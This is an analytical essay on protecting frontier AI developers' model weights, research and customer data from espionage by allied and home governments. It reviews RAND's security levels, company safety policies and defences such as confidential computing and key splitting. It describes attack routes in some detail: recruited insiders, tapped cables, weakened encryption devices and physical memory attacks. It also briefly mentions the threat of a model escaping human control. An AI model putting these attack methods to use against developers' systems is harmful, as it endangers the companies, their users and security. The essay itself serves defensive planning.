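The count does show that the appendix freely cites American operations as proof that an attack is possible. For intentional backdoors, nearly all the examples that name a state are American. A developer that ignored the cases involving friendly governments would lose its best evidence for some of the attacks it is supposed to prepare for.

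The appendix hardly mentions friendly states other than the United States. Germany appears only as the CIA's partner in Crypto AG. The appendix omits GCHQ's hacking of Belgacom and the French and Israeli operations against American companies, although all were public long before 2024 and fit methods on the list. It also has no case in which a friendly service took an allied company's technology, so readers could conclude that American agencies are highly capable and that allies don't use their own capabilities against each other's industries.

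In three of the 30 items, a government acted on its own soil against its own people or companies: Carnivore, the seizure of data centres in Myanmar, and the detention of Sidd Bikkannavar, a NASA employee. American border officers detained Bikkannavar when he returned from Chile and pressured him into letting them search a phone that belonged to another part of the US government. The warning in chapter 5 describes operations of this kind.

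### The companies' own policies

Frontier developers publish policies that tie a model's security to how dangerous it is. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required its ASL-3 security standard to stop attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, as well as the most sophisticated insiders.

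That exclusion applied to every state, friendly or not. An operation aimed at individual engineers, like GCHQ's at Belgacom, would have been out of scope. The company reasoned that the models concerned should not add much to what such attackers could already do. This makes sense if the fear is that a thief will use the model to build a weapon, since a state like Britain can already build weapons without it. It is less convincing if an ally wants to use the model for spying or to obtain customers' conversations. Anthropic said that more capable models would need protection against state-level attackers, a category that again did not distinguish allies from enemies.

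Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels. It recommends protection in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL4 is meant to stop standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, and its definition does not exempt the NSA or GCHQ. Taken literally, SL4 requires Google DeepMind to be able to keep out the intelligence services of both its home governments when they act without a legal order.

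OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists security controls for models with "High" capability, such as layered defences, restricted access, supply-chain checks and independent audits. It doesn't grade attackers as RAND does, so it is harder to tell which state operations the controls are meant to withstand. For the next level, "Critical", the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate controls.

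None of the three policies, in these versions, appears to name a home or allied government as an attacker, but they don't exclude such governments either. A security engineer could apply any of them to GCHQ as written, but would have to come up with the idea independently.

### Protecting research secrets

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND extends its framework to training methods and other research knowledge. The report keeps the five tiers and adds five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5. The twenty experts in the main workshop ranked human spying as the top threat.

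The new report has better examples of spying by friendly governments than the old one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that in 2004, Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor. They planted listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over oil and gas worth billions of dollars. Australia was not a military adversary of East Timor, and had led the force that restored order there in 1999. The report also cites the NSA's tampering with equipment bound for Syria's state telecoms company.

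But the list of methods, which now has 44 entries, lacks several from the 2024 list. Three of the missing entries depend heavily on a government's influence over companies: organisationally approved access, intentional backdoors in encryption, and large-scale access to zero-days. The entry on suppliers still covers some of this, since it includes tampering with equipment and mentions Crypto AG. No entry obviously replaces the one that came closest to a court order.

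The recommended defences treat allied governments very differently from the home government. At ISL5, only people cleared by a single country, such as "cleared U.S. persons", may access the most sensitive research. The developer must not routinely share this research with foreign governments or with staff who are foreign nationals. This is the most explicit treatment of allies in any of these documents, and it excludes them along with all other foreign governments. The home government gets a say in who may work on the research, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a developer might need to coordinate with the government's clearance system.

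A rule like this would force Google DeepMind to choose between British and American clearances or split its research between them. American developers would also lose many of their researchers, as Anthropic briefly did under the export order of June 2026.

At lower security levels, the report lets the developer decide which states to treat as threats. ISL4 requires staff to get approval before travelling to "high-risk destinations", but the report does not list them. A developer that thinks only of China would not count Paris as high-risk, though it might if it considered that French agents have spied on business travellers.

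### Help from the national security community

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so "will likely require assistance from the national security community". When Anthropic announced version 3 of its policy in February 2026, it cited this judgement to illustrate that a single company may be unable to build some safeguards alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly say that some ISL4 and ISL5 measures might not be achievable without the government.

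The advice is sensible, because few people outside intelligence agencies have experience defending against other intelligence agencies. But it means an agency in the top tier of attackers may help design the defences against that tier. SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security, twice as many as SL4. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer stops an attacker half the time. An outsider then gets through all eight about once in 256 attempts. An agency that helped build four of the layers, and knows a way past them, gets through about once in 16. The layers are still independent for everyone else, so auditors who considered only foreign attackers would find nothing wrong.

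The most detailed work on SL5 comes from a task force run by an American non-profit, the Institute for Security and Technology. According to the institute's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, chip suppliers and "national security leaders". It aims for security that can withstand "the most capable nation-state actors". Elsewhere the same page describes the threat as "bad actors and nation-state adversaries", which is narrower because an ally can be very capable without being an adversary.

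The task force's *Threat Model* defines its primary adversaries by ability and names no country. They are the top-priority operations of the world's most cyber-capable institutions, with the same 1,000 experts and $1 billion as OC5. One of the document's main intended uses is for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. Many governments, including friendly ones, would want what such a developer has.

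The people behind these plans are more specific about whom they want to protect. In the talk *Security* (2025), one of the task force's leaders said its mission was to make SL5 an option for "US AI labs" within three years, and discussed why security still matters if China is catching up. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach that level. The proposal starts from AI's growing role in America's economy, defence and critical infrastructure. Both present SL5 as something the United States needs for its own security. That is compatible with keeping out allied services, but it makes the American government a partner in the project.

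The technical requirements reflect that partnership. The task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* builds on rules that the US government wrote to protect its own secrets, including the Defense Department's cloud security baseline for classified data and the intelligence agencies' specifications for secure rooms. These are among the most demanding published rules, and a standard written without them would probably be weaker against every attacker. But the government wrote them to protect itself from outsiders, so it had no reason to treat itself as a threat.

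The difficulty is greatest for encryption. The task force's *Open Questions* include whether SL5 needs "NSA Type 1" cryptography or whether "FIPS 140-3 Level 3" is enough for the stated threat. The NSA certifies Type 1 equipment for classified information, while FIPS 140-3 is NIST's standard for encryption products in general. Against a Chinese or French service, the choice is between two strengths of protection. A developer that also wanted to keep out the NSA would have to trust either equipment the agency certified or the standards process that once approved Dual_EC, a random number generator widely suspected of containing an NSA backdoor.

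## Why friendly governments are left out, and whether they should be

The people who write security plans for AI developers have said little in public about why those plans leave out friendly governments. Developers may depend too much on their own government to call it a threat, or hear too little about Western spying. They may fear legal trouble, think resistance is hopeless, or have more dangerous enemies to deal with first. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and companies may be franker in their internal plans than in their published ones. But each explanation should leave different evidence in the public record, so outsiders can at least check for it.

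### Dependence on the home government

A developer that relies on American agencies for warnings, contracts and clearances has a reason not to describe them as attackers. Good evidence that a developer left them out for this reason would be a draft plan that named the NSA and a final version that didn't, or a former employee who remembered being ordered to drop the subject. Neither has appeared in public, but there is plenty of evidence of close ties between developers and the agencies.

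OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, on its board in 2024. The next year Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who used to run cybersecurity at the NSA, to an advisory council. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites Reuters figures on people hired to protect companies from spies. Anthropic had hired 33 in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine. The figures count jobs, so they don't show how many hires came from intelligence agencies. But OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Anthropic has recruited from the agencies to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles, according to Constantin.

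This explanation fits the timing poorly, because Anthropic and OpenAI published the first versions of their safety policies in 2023, before Nakasone joined the board and before most of this hiring. The explanation may fit RAND better, since RAND gets most of its income from the American government. But RAND's report freely cites American operations as examples of what an attacker can do, and an institute afraid of offending the agencies would probably have left those examples out.

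Money probably matters less than goodwill. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) calls intelligence and Pentagon contracts lifelines for AI companies whose valuations may fall. That seems too strong for Anthropic, whose Pentagon contract was small compared with its other revenue. The value of official warnings is also disputed. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they help companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives call the help one-sided. Anthropic's lawsuits show that a developer with close government ties will still fight the government in public over something it cares about.

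### Regin and what security firms publish

Security teams learn about attackers largely from firms that sell cybersecurity products. If those firms publish less about Western operations, a security plan based on their reports could miss friendly intelligence services without anyone deciding to leave them out. The best test of whether they publish less would be to compare how long they wait to report on Western malware with how long they wait to report on other malware. There seems to be no such study, but one case is well documented.

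Investigators found the Regin malware at Belgacom, the Belgian telecoms company that GCHQ hacked. They also found it on EU computers that the NSA had targeted, according to The Intercept (2014). Regin installs itself in stages, each loading the next, and some of its parts date back to 2003. Ronald Prins, whose company Fox-IT worked on the clean-up at Belgacom, called it the most sophisticated malware he had ever studied.

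The American firm Symantec announced the existence of the Regin malware on 23 November 2014. Schneier's *Antivirus Companies Should Be More Open About Their Government Malware Discoveries* reports that Symantec, Kaspersky of Russia and F-Secure of Finland already had samples from 2008 or 2009 in their files. Microsoft and F-Secure had been detecting and removing it since 2011. Customers with up-to-date antivirus software may have been safe, but because the firms said nothing in public, anyone writing a list of likely attackers would not have known about Regin.

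The firms gave different reasons for waiting. Techdirt's *Security Researchers Withheld Regin Malware Details For 'Global Security' Reasons* (2014) quotes Fox-IT's Prins telling Mashable, "We didn't want to interfere with NSA/GCHQ operations." But Fox-IT had a confidentiality agreement with Belgacom that would have kept it quiet anyway. F-Secure said that customers had asked it not to discuss what it found on their networks. Kaspersky had tracked Regin for several years and hurried out a report only when a journalist's questions suggested that a competitor was about to publish.

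Schneier guesses that none of the firms wanted to publish an incomplete picture of such complicated malware. Kaspersky's silence supports his guess, because a Russian company had no obvious reason to protect the NSA. Prins's remark is good evidence of deference at one firm, but it doesn't explain why the others stayed silent.

Firms can also disclose a flaw without naming who exploited it. In 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that Google had exposed and shut down a hacking campaign that turned out to be a Western government's counterterrorism operation. Google described the flaws but didn't say who had been using them.

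Research on the wider pattern is only indirect evidence. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018. Of the 629 reports from commercial firms, only 82 discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists and charities, and only 22 made them the main subject. Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that public reports are mostly advertisements for paid services, so firms favour unusual techniques and famous victims, and neglect victims who can't pay.

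That argument explains why reports overlook poor victims better than it explains why they might overlook Western attackers. A firm that caught GCHQ inside a large telecoms company could advertise itself by reporting a new technique used against a rich victim. It would need some other reason to stay quiet, such as having government customers of its own. Techdirt suspects this is why Microsoft refused to comment on Regin, but offers no proof.

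Even so, such a bias could badly mislead planners. If hostile states ran 90 operations and friendly ones 30, and firms published 60% of the hostile operations but only 10% of the friendly ones, readers would see 54 hostile operations and three friendly ones. The friendly share would look like about 5% when it was 25%.

But a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. Snowden's leaks filled in much of what security firms left out. RAND's report used those leaks, which showed what American agencies could do, but still didn't discuss the agencies as a separate threat.

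### Fear of looking obstructive

A written plan to keep out the FBI could hurt a developer in court. Under American law, destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove intent, and they might quote a plan that listed the bureau as an adversary. Legal advice to a developer on this point would be strong evidence that such fears shaped its plan, but no such advice is public.

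The fear would be understandable but probably exaggerated. It is generally legal for a company to build a system whose contents it can't read, and Apple sells one. A 1994 American wiretap law doesn't let agencies dictate how phone companies design their equipment. In December 2013, weeks after the reports that the NSA and GCHQ had tapped Google's and Yahoo's cables, Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, wrote that government snooping might now be an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled and patient attacker. Microsoft was a large government supplier, and nobody prosecuted it. Like Smith, an AI developer could object to governments that bypass the legal process while accepting orders that go through it.

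Fear of obstruction also can't explain why plans leave out allied services. No American law requires a company in San Francisco to let in French spies. British notices can bind a foreign company with British users, but they don't require it to tolerate a secret break-in.

### Whether resistance is futile

Planners consider some attacks that they couldn't stop. RAND's list of attack methods includes military takeover, and RAND designed a fifth security level that it doubted any company could reach alone. So planners don't seem to leave out friendly governments just because they couldn't stop one from using its police powers to seize a developer's servers and arrest its staff.

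Developers also can't yet keep out hostile states. Two summaries of a December 2026 Financial Times report describe security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and industrial spies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) puts them at or just below it. Being unable to stop an attacker is therefore not a good reason to ignore it, since the same reasoning would justify ignoring China.

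The argument is right about open force. But an intelligence service usually wants to read something without being noticed, and federal agents seizing a company's servers would quickly make the news. A developer that makes secret access harder may push its government towards a formal order, which the company's lawyers can at least review and perhaps challenge.

### The case for putting hostile states first

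The best reason for leaving friendly governments out is that security teams have limited time and need to prioritize. Hostile states are more likely both to steal a model and to do serious harm with it.

A hostile state has more to gain from theft than an ally does, and less to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a Chinese agency can't simply become a customer. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so the United States has fewer friendly arrangements left to withdraw as punishment. In the earlier invented example, an ally without lawful access expected to lose 30 units by spying. A hostile state that would lose only 50 units if caught would have an expected loss of 10, at the same one-in-five chance of being caught.

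The known cases fit this. Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing Google's AI secrets concerned China. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) quotes a former FBI director as saying that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation "every 12 hours", or about 730 a year. That number covers every industry and partly reflects where the FBI chooses to look. But American prosecutors have also charged people with stealing for Israel and Japan, so if allies were stealing from AI developers on anything like China's scale, at least a few cases would probably have reached court by now.

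Hostile states are also more likely than friendly ones to use a stolen model for attacks. In February 2024 American agencies and their Five Eyes partners warned that Chinese state hackers had entered American energy, water, transport and communications networks, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. A model that finds software flaws would help with such intrusions. Britain or France might use the same model to read a few ministers' email, but neither has an obvious reason to disrupt American infrastructure.

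Experienced staff are also scarce, according to a former Secret Service agent quoted by Ma. An engineer who spends a month looking for a back door in NSA-certified equipment can't spend that month protecting against stolen passwords, which any attacker can use. Better password security would also help against GCHQ. A developer that prepares for China's best hackers therefore gets much of its protection against allied hackers without discussing them.

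These reasons justify spending most of the effort on hostile states. They are less convincing as an explanation for why the published plans don't mention friendly governments, since a planner who had considered them and ranked them low could have said so in a sentence. Anthropic gave its reasons when it excluded states' targeted operations from one of its security standards, but no developer appears to have published a similar statement about allies.

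### The case against leaving them out

Preparing for China protects a developer against other states only where they would attack in the same way. China can't send an American company a secret Section 702 directive or certify the encryption equipment that the company buys. The company would also welcome a visiting official from GCHQ much more readily than one from China. If a friendly service did have to break in, it would be at least as hard to detect as a Chinese one, judging by Regin.

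Alliances can also change faster than buildings and equipment. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran in the late 1970s, and the government that came to power in 1979 kept them. Model weights become outdated much faster than fighters, so an old stolen copy would matter less. Hidden access to a data centre could matter more, because it could still be used to steal new material after the alliance ends. As Arnold points out, secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build. A developer planning them now can't know which governments will be on good terms with its own when they are finished, as the recent strain between the United States and its allies shows.

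A friendly service can also lose what it takes. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold secrets to Russia from 2007 until his arrest in 2012, including intelligence that other Five Eyes countries had shared with Canada. Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group American prosecutors had linked to China was using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers began leaking the agency's tools. The group may have copied them from an attack it observed. If an ally secretly took a model and then lost it to Russia, the developer might not know the ally's copy had ever existed. A hostile state could therefore get a model through an ally's theft, so even a planner who cares only about hostile states has a reason to prevent it.

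The ranking of threats also changes outside the United States. Many European companies, including developers, use American chips and cloud services, which the NSA is very well placed to monitor. Because of Section 702, a foreign ministry that uses an American model may well think the American government is more likely than China to read its conversations. Ranking China first makes sense for an American company protecting its weights, but may be wrong for its foreign customers.

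### Allied agencies as partners in defence

Several proposals would give friendly governments a larger part in protecting AI. The most developed is *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. Its four authors include Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, then RAND's president. The essay calls for the United States and its allies to build a joint defence around the British and American AI safety institutes, with a public body that could work inside companies to assess the most dangerous threats.

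This body would do much more than test finished products. Zelikow and colleagues expect it to need models deliberately trained for their "capacity to do terrible harm", so that defenders can recognise what an enemy might build. It might also combine companies' models with classified data. Governments would need enough continuing access to the most advanced models to decide when to take "extraordinary measures" to secure them.

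The proposal assumes that the danger comes mainly from outside the group. It would have the American government assess two kinds of threat: what "the worst people and governments in the world" could do with advanced models, and a model that escapes human control. Neither covers a partner that uses its place in the group to copy a company's work. Under the proposal, the new body would protect companies' intellectual property and stay at arm's length from regulators. But the essay also describes officials' efforts to connect the safety institutes more closely with intelligence and defence agencies, the parts of government most likely to want the models for themselves.

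Another assumption is that partners will stay partners. The essay acknowledges that they may not, and recalls that Britain and the United States worked closely on nuclear weapons during the Second World War, fell out, and later repaired the relationship. Congress ended most of that cooperation in 1946 and restored it only in 1958. During the war, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom Britain had sent to work on the American bomb, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The essay is therefore cautious about membership, and warns against bringing in the rest of the Five Eyes by "automatic reflex".

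It also reports that officials in both capitals preferred to keep the civilian institutes in the lead. By mid-2026 the NSA's director was deciding which American models qualified for government testing. A developer that had agreed to share its models with a civilian laboratory would have been dealing with a spy agency less than two years later, even though its allies had not changed.

Arnold would go further within the United States. Staff who work on the riskiest models would need government clearances, government auditors would inspect the data centres, and a new classification system would treat the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. He also supports a bill under which the NSA would write a security playbook for developers, and wants the FBI to help. Arnold has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, so he isn't naive about officials. But his proposal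 depends on auditors never misusing what they see, and classification would leave fewer outsiders able to check that they don't.

Companies may resist for their own reasons. Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) reports the view of Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute that some developers might not want the kind of oversight that defence companies accept. In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (2026), Deeks and Eichensehr want Congress to investigate which important companies are at risk of espionage, and to push both the companies and the executive branch to improve. One advantage of involving Congress is that it doesn't run spies.

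The case for partnership is still strong. Intelligence agencies can see attack preparations that no company could, and they sometimes share what they know. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and Microsoft fixed it. A developer can welcome such warnings without giving the agency an account on its servers.

### Likely, harmful and worth planning for

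People who argue about friendly governments often treat three separate claims as one: that an attack is likely, that it would do great harm, and that planning for it is worth the cost. Any of these can be true without the others. The table uses invented figures for one year. Its last column gives the loss a developer could prevent with the best available measure costing one unit.

| Attack | Chance | Harm | Expected loss | Loss prevented |
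|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state steals the weights | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| An ally steals the weights | 1% | 500 | 5 | 2.5 |
| A friendly service secretly alters a model | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 5 |
| The home government openly seizes the servers | 2% | 500 | 10 | 0 |

Secret tampering is the least likely of these attacks, but its expected loss is twice that of allied theft because the harm would be so great. Open seizure has the same expected loss as tampering, but spending money to prevent it would be a waste because security measures don't stop federal agents with a warrant.

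A developer with one unit to spend should spend it on defending against the hostile state. With three units, it should also protect itself against tampering and allied theft, unless a second measure against the hostile state would prevent more loss than those protections would. A second measure might do so, because developers' basic security is still weak. But each further measure against the same attacker will usually achieve less, and at some point the cheap precautions against friendly services will prevent more loss for the same money.

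The table leaves out the secret reading of customers' conversations because its entry would depend on whose losses count. An American developer might lose nothing if its government read a foreign ministry's conversations and nobody found out. The ministry could lose a great deal, and it has no say in how the developer spends its security budget.

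## Which defences work against a friendly government

A developer that starts planning for attacks by friendly governments can keep most of its existing defences. Encryption works the same way whoever the attacker is, and a rule that two people must approve each copy of the weights hinders a British agent as much as a Chinese one. The defences it can add are mostly legal. It can sue its own government or tell the public about a demand, which would achieve nothing against a Chinese hacking group.

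| Route | Controls that help | Whom they work against | Cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited staff | Several approvals for each copy of the weights; research divided into compartments | Every attacker | Slower work | What people remember |
| Interception | Encryption of all internal traffic | Every attacker | Some computing power; careful handling of keys | Size and timing of traffic; points where a server decrypts it |
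| Hacked engineers | Hardware that keeps data encrypted in use; tamper-evident logs | Every attacker without influence over the chip maker | 1–3% of speed when answering users, 10–13% in training | Whatever the engineer can do without approval |
| Spoiled equipment | Two encryption devices in a row, from different countries | Every attacker, though the choice of countries matters mainly against friendly ones | Twice the equipment | AI chips, which have few alternative makers |
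| Secret orders | Keys held by customers; keys split between countries; legal challenge | Customers' keys: every attacker. The others: mainly friendly governments | Less monitoring for misuse; legal fees | Anything the developer can still read or change |
| Secret cooperation | Approvers with different managers; outside review | Mainly the home government | More people know about sensitive work | A deal that includes all the approvers |
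| Open control | Legal challenge; disclosure; tests inside sealed hardware | Friendly governments | Lost contracts and goodwill | The power to block sales or demand the weights |

### Encryption in transit and in use

Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centres after 2013. A developer should also encrypt every connection between its servers, so that no cable or switch inside the building carries readable data. The two servers can agree on a temporary key for each connection and then erase it. A government that records the traffic and later gets the servers' permanent keys still can't read the recording. However, a mathematical weakness like those reported in December 2026 might let the government work out the temporary keys.

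This protection ends when a computer has to process the data. Cohere's *Security Model* notes that whoever supplies the servers can normally read anything in the servers' memory. Confidential computing can prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the cloud company's staff and software can access only encrypted data. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it has loaded. A developer can check the attestation and release the key to its weights only if the chip is running the approved program. RAND adds that this program must output only the model's answers.

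Confidential computing slows models only modestly when they are answering users. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same eight-chip server with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its speed when answering users and 10–13% in training, while badly configured ones lost 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but the comparison was fair. A 10% loss of speed would still add more than $50 million to the cost of a $500 million training run.

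Users of confidential computing must trust the chip's maker. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead write in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, that it "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". Users have to assume that AMD put no back door in the silicon and keeps its master keys safe. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the root secret from one generation of AMD server chips. With that secret, an attacker could forge attestations and make an unprotected machine look protected. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so a French developer can rely on their chips much more for protection against a dishonest technician than against the NSA.

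Users must also trust whoever controls the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which someone inserts a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. One of them, TEE.fail, works because the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text, so an attacker can work out secrets by watching for repeats. Intel (2025) said that its protection still does not cover physical attacks of this kind. Guards keep most attackers away from the memory slots, but an allied government with a warrant could send its own technicians into a data centre on its soil.

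NVIDIA promotes confidential computing as a way to run a developer's model on a customer's premises while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. A foreign ministry could then hold its conversations in its own building, and the American developer would have nothing to hand over to the American government. But the weights would be less safe from the ally, because the ministry's government would have the machines and as much time as it liked to attack them.

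### Approvals, limits and logs

RAND recommends that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy. At least two people should also approve any change to the programs that read the weights, because someone who can alter those programs could copy the weights without approval. Anthropic has required two people to authorise access to its weights since it introduced its ASL-3 protections, but the May 2025 version of its policy did not require those protections to stop insiders who work for a state.

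Limiting outgoing data is a second barrier, but it is weaker than the size of the model file suggests. A model often works well with four bits per weight instead of sixteen, which shrinks a two-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes. At one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 500 days to copy it out instead of five and a half years. RAND warns that even a quarter of some models might be dangerous, and suggests setting limits as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size. Its experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work.

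Research methods need a different defence because a person can reveal them in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on dividing research into compartments, so that few people know a whole method. This could slow AI progress. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and researchers who can't discuss their work will probably find fewer such improvements.

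A tamper-evident log makes it hard to hide an access afterwards. Each entry includes a fingerprint, a short number computed from the text of the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party each day, that party can detect a rewritten log without being able to read it. RAND also recommends sending the log over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder can't reach it.

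The log is useful only if someone who reads it is free to act. RAND suggests that staff tell bodies such as the FBI about illegitimate access if a senior person at the company is involved. This is poor advice if the senior person is helping the FBI. Staff need somewhere else to report it, such as an outside law firm or, in the United States, an agency's inspector general.

### Who holds the keys

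RAND's highest security level requires that nobody be able to recover a lost key to the weights. This removes the emergency access that a legal department, or an intruder posing as one, might use. It also means that a mistake could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The developer can still access the weights with a working key.

If customers hold the keys to their own stored conversations, a stolen or subpoenaed copy is unreadable without their help. The model still has to process each question unencrypted, so the developer also needs confidential computing. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that with this combination the provider can't read users' questions and no subpoena can compel it to produce them. That is right about data the provider can't decrypt, but it overstates the protection against governments, because an order might require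 the provider to change the system.

In one design that Anthropic has described, a server decrypts each request, processes it and encrypts it again before passing it on, so an intruder on that server could read the conversations, much as the NSA could at the point where Google removed its encryption. The weights are simpler to protect because they can stay encrypted until they reach a trusted program that never releases them. Hiding conversations also makes it harder to catch users who are planning crimes, unless the developer runs automated checks inside the protected hardware.

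### Splitting control between countries

A developer can split a key so that no single holder can use it. Suppose the key is 7. The developer draws a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step, then gives one holder the height after one step (10), a second the height after two (13) and a third the height after three (16). Any two holders can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One holder alone has a single point, and a line through that point could start at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, so that one holder's number reveals nothing about the key.

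Larger groups can use the same method. *HE-OFT* (2026) uses a version in which decryption requires a chosen minimum number of holders. In *EigenAI* (2026), the holders release their shares only to hardware that proves it is running approved code, so no employee needs to see the assembled key.

If the holders of a split key are in different countries, a government with power over one of them gets only one share. Suppose each of three holders has a 5% chance per year of losing its share to a government, and a separate 5% chance of being unable to supply it. If any two shares are enough, there is about a 0.7% chance that governments can assemble the key, and the same chance that the developer can't. If all three are needed, the first chance falls to about 0.01%, but the second rises to 14%. These figures hold only if the governments act separately, so the United States, Britain and Australia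 would be a poor choice of countries.

The legal effect of splitting a key is less certain than the mathematics. American providers must produce data they control, wherever it is, so giving a share of the key to the developer's own Swiss subsidiary would add little protection. An independent Swiss foundation with a contractual right to refuse to return the share would be better. An American judge might still penalise the developer for failing to get the share back, especially if the developer had split the key to defeat court orders. No frontier developer appears to have announced such an arrangement, so no court has tested one.

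Splitting the model itself is harder, because its parts exchange data constantly while it runs. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires each protected area for weights to be in a single building and forbids direct network links between such areas. A developer can instead keep a complete copy in a second country. This helps if one government closes a site but also puts the weights within reach of another government.

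### Equipment from more than one country

The same draft standard calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. The requirement comes from an NSA rule meant to guard against flaws in one company's product. Two American suppliers would satisfy the rule but give little assurance against the NSA. To protect against the NSA, the developer would need at least one supplier from a country outside American influence, and preferably devices that use different algorithms.

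A second supplier helps only if an attacker has to defeat both devices. If each has a 10% chance of containing a back door, the chance that both do is 1%. The server that Asad and Grunseid tested relies on both an Intel processor and Nvidia chips for its protection, so an attacker needs to defeat only one of them. If each maker's part had a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one did would be 19%. The developer can test samples before accepting a delivery, as the standard recommends, but a weakened random-number generator would probably pass.

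### Three attacks on an invented developer

Suppose an American developer with a two-terabyte model rents a data centre in an allied country and buys its encryption devices from a company there. Twenty engineers, two from each of ten countries, can copy the weights.

The ally's intelligence service first tries to recruit an engineer. If each of the 20 engineers has a 2% chance of working for a service in a given year, there is a 33% chance that at least one does, and one agent is enough to make a copy. The developer then requires a second approver, whom the system picks at random from the other 19. There is about a 6% chance that two of the 20 are agents, and the system would pair them on about one attempt in 19, so the chance of a successful copy falls to roughly 0.3% per attempt. Random choice also means that the second approver usually comes from a different country, so one government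 would struggle to put pressure on both families. But the second approval does not protect training methods, and a careless colleague might approve a request without reading it.

Next the service taps the cable between the two sites. It can record the weights in the 160 seconds they take to cross a 100-gigabit link, then decrypt them, because it has persuaded the local manufacturer of the encryption devices to weaken them. The developer adds a second device from another country and encrypts the file separately before sending it, so the service now has to defeat three layers of encryption. For the largest transfers, the developer can move the weights on encrypted drives instead, though someone then has to guard the drives.

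Finally, suppose the ally's government secretly orders the owner of the data centre to copy a neighbouring country's diplomatic conversations. Without confidential computing, the owner's staff can read them from the servers' memory, and the developer never hears of the order. If the servers use confidential computing, the owner can hand over only encrypted data. The government could send technicians to insert a device at the memory slots, but they would have to switch the server off, and it would need its key again to restart. If two of the three key shares are in other countries, their holders can refuse to release them until someone trusted has inspected the machine. The diplomats lose their service in the meantime, because confidential computing can't keep a server running.

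If Washington ordered the developer to copy the diplomats' conversations, the developer could approve a new program that does this, and the hardware would run it. The attestation would show that the program had changed, but only to someone who checks the attestation and knows what the old program did. The developer could make secret changes harder by requiring a holder in another country to approve each new program, or by publishing a fingerprint of every version, as Apple does for the servers that run its cloud AI.

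### Courts, disclosure and outside review

A company can challenge only the orders it knows about. Contracts with data centres should therefore require the owners to tell the developer about any order they may legally disclose. The developer should have a lawyer and an engineer read each order together, since the lawyer may not notice that a small software change gives access to everyone's data. Challenges have had mixed results. Yahoo lost in 2008, but Anthropic's lawsuit kept the Pentagon's boycott on hold for months.

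Disclosure works best when a developer describes its system before any order arrives. If customers know that the developer can't read their stored conversations, a government that wants access may have to force a visible change, as Britain did when Apple withdrew its encrypted backups. Some companies have published a statement that they have received no secret orders, which they remove if it stops being true. Removing it gives customers only a vague warning, and it is unclear whether a court could make a company leave a false statement in place.

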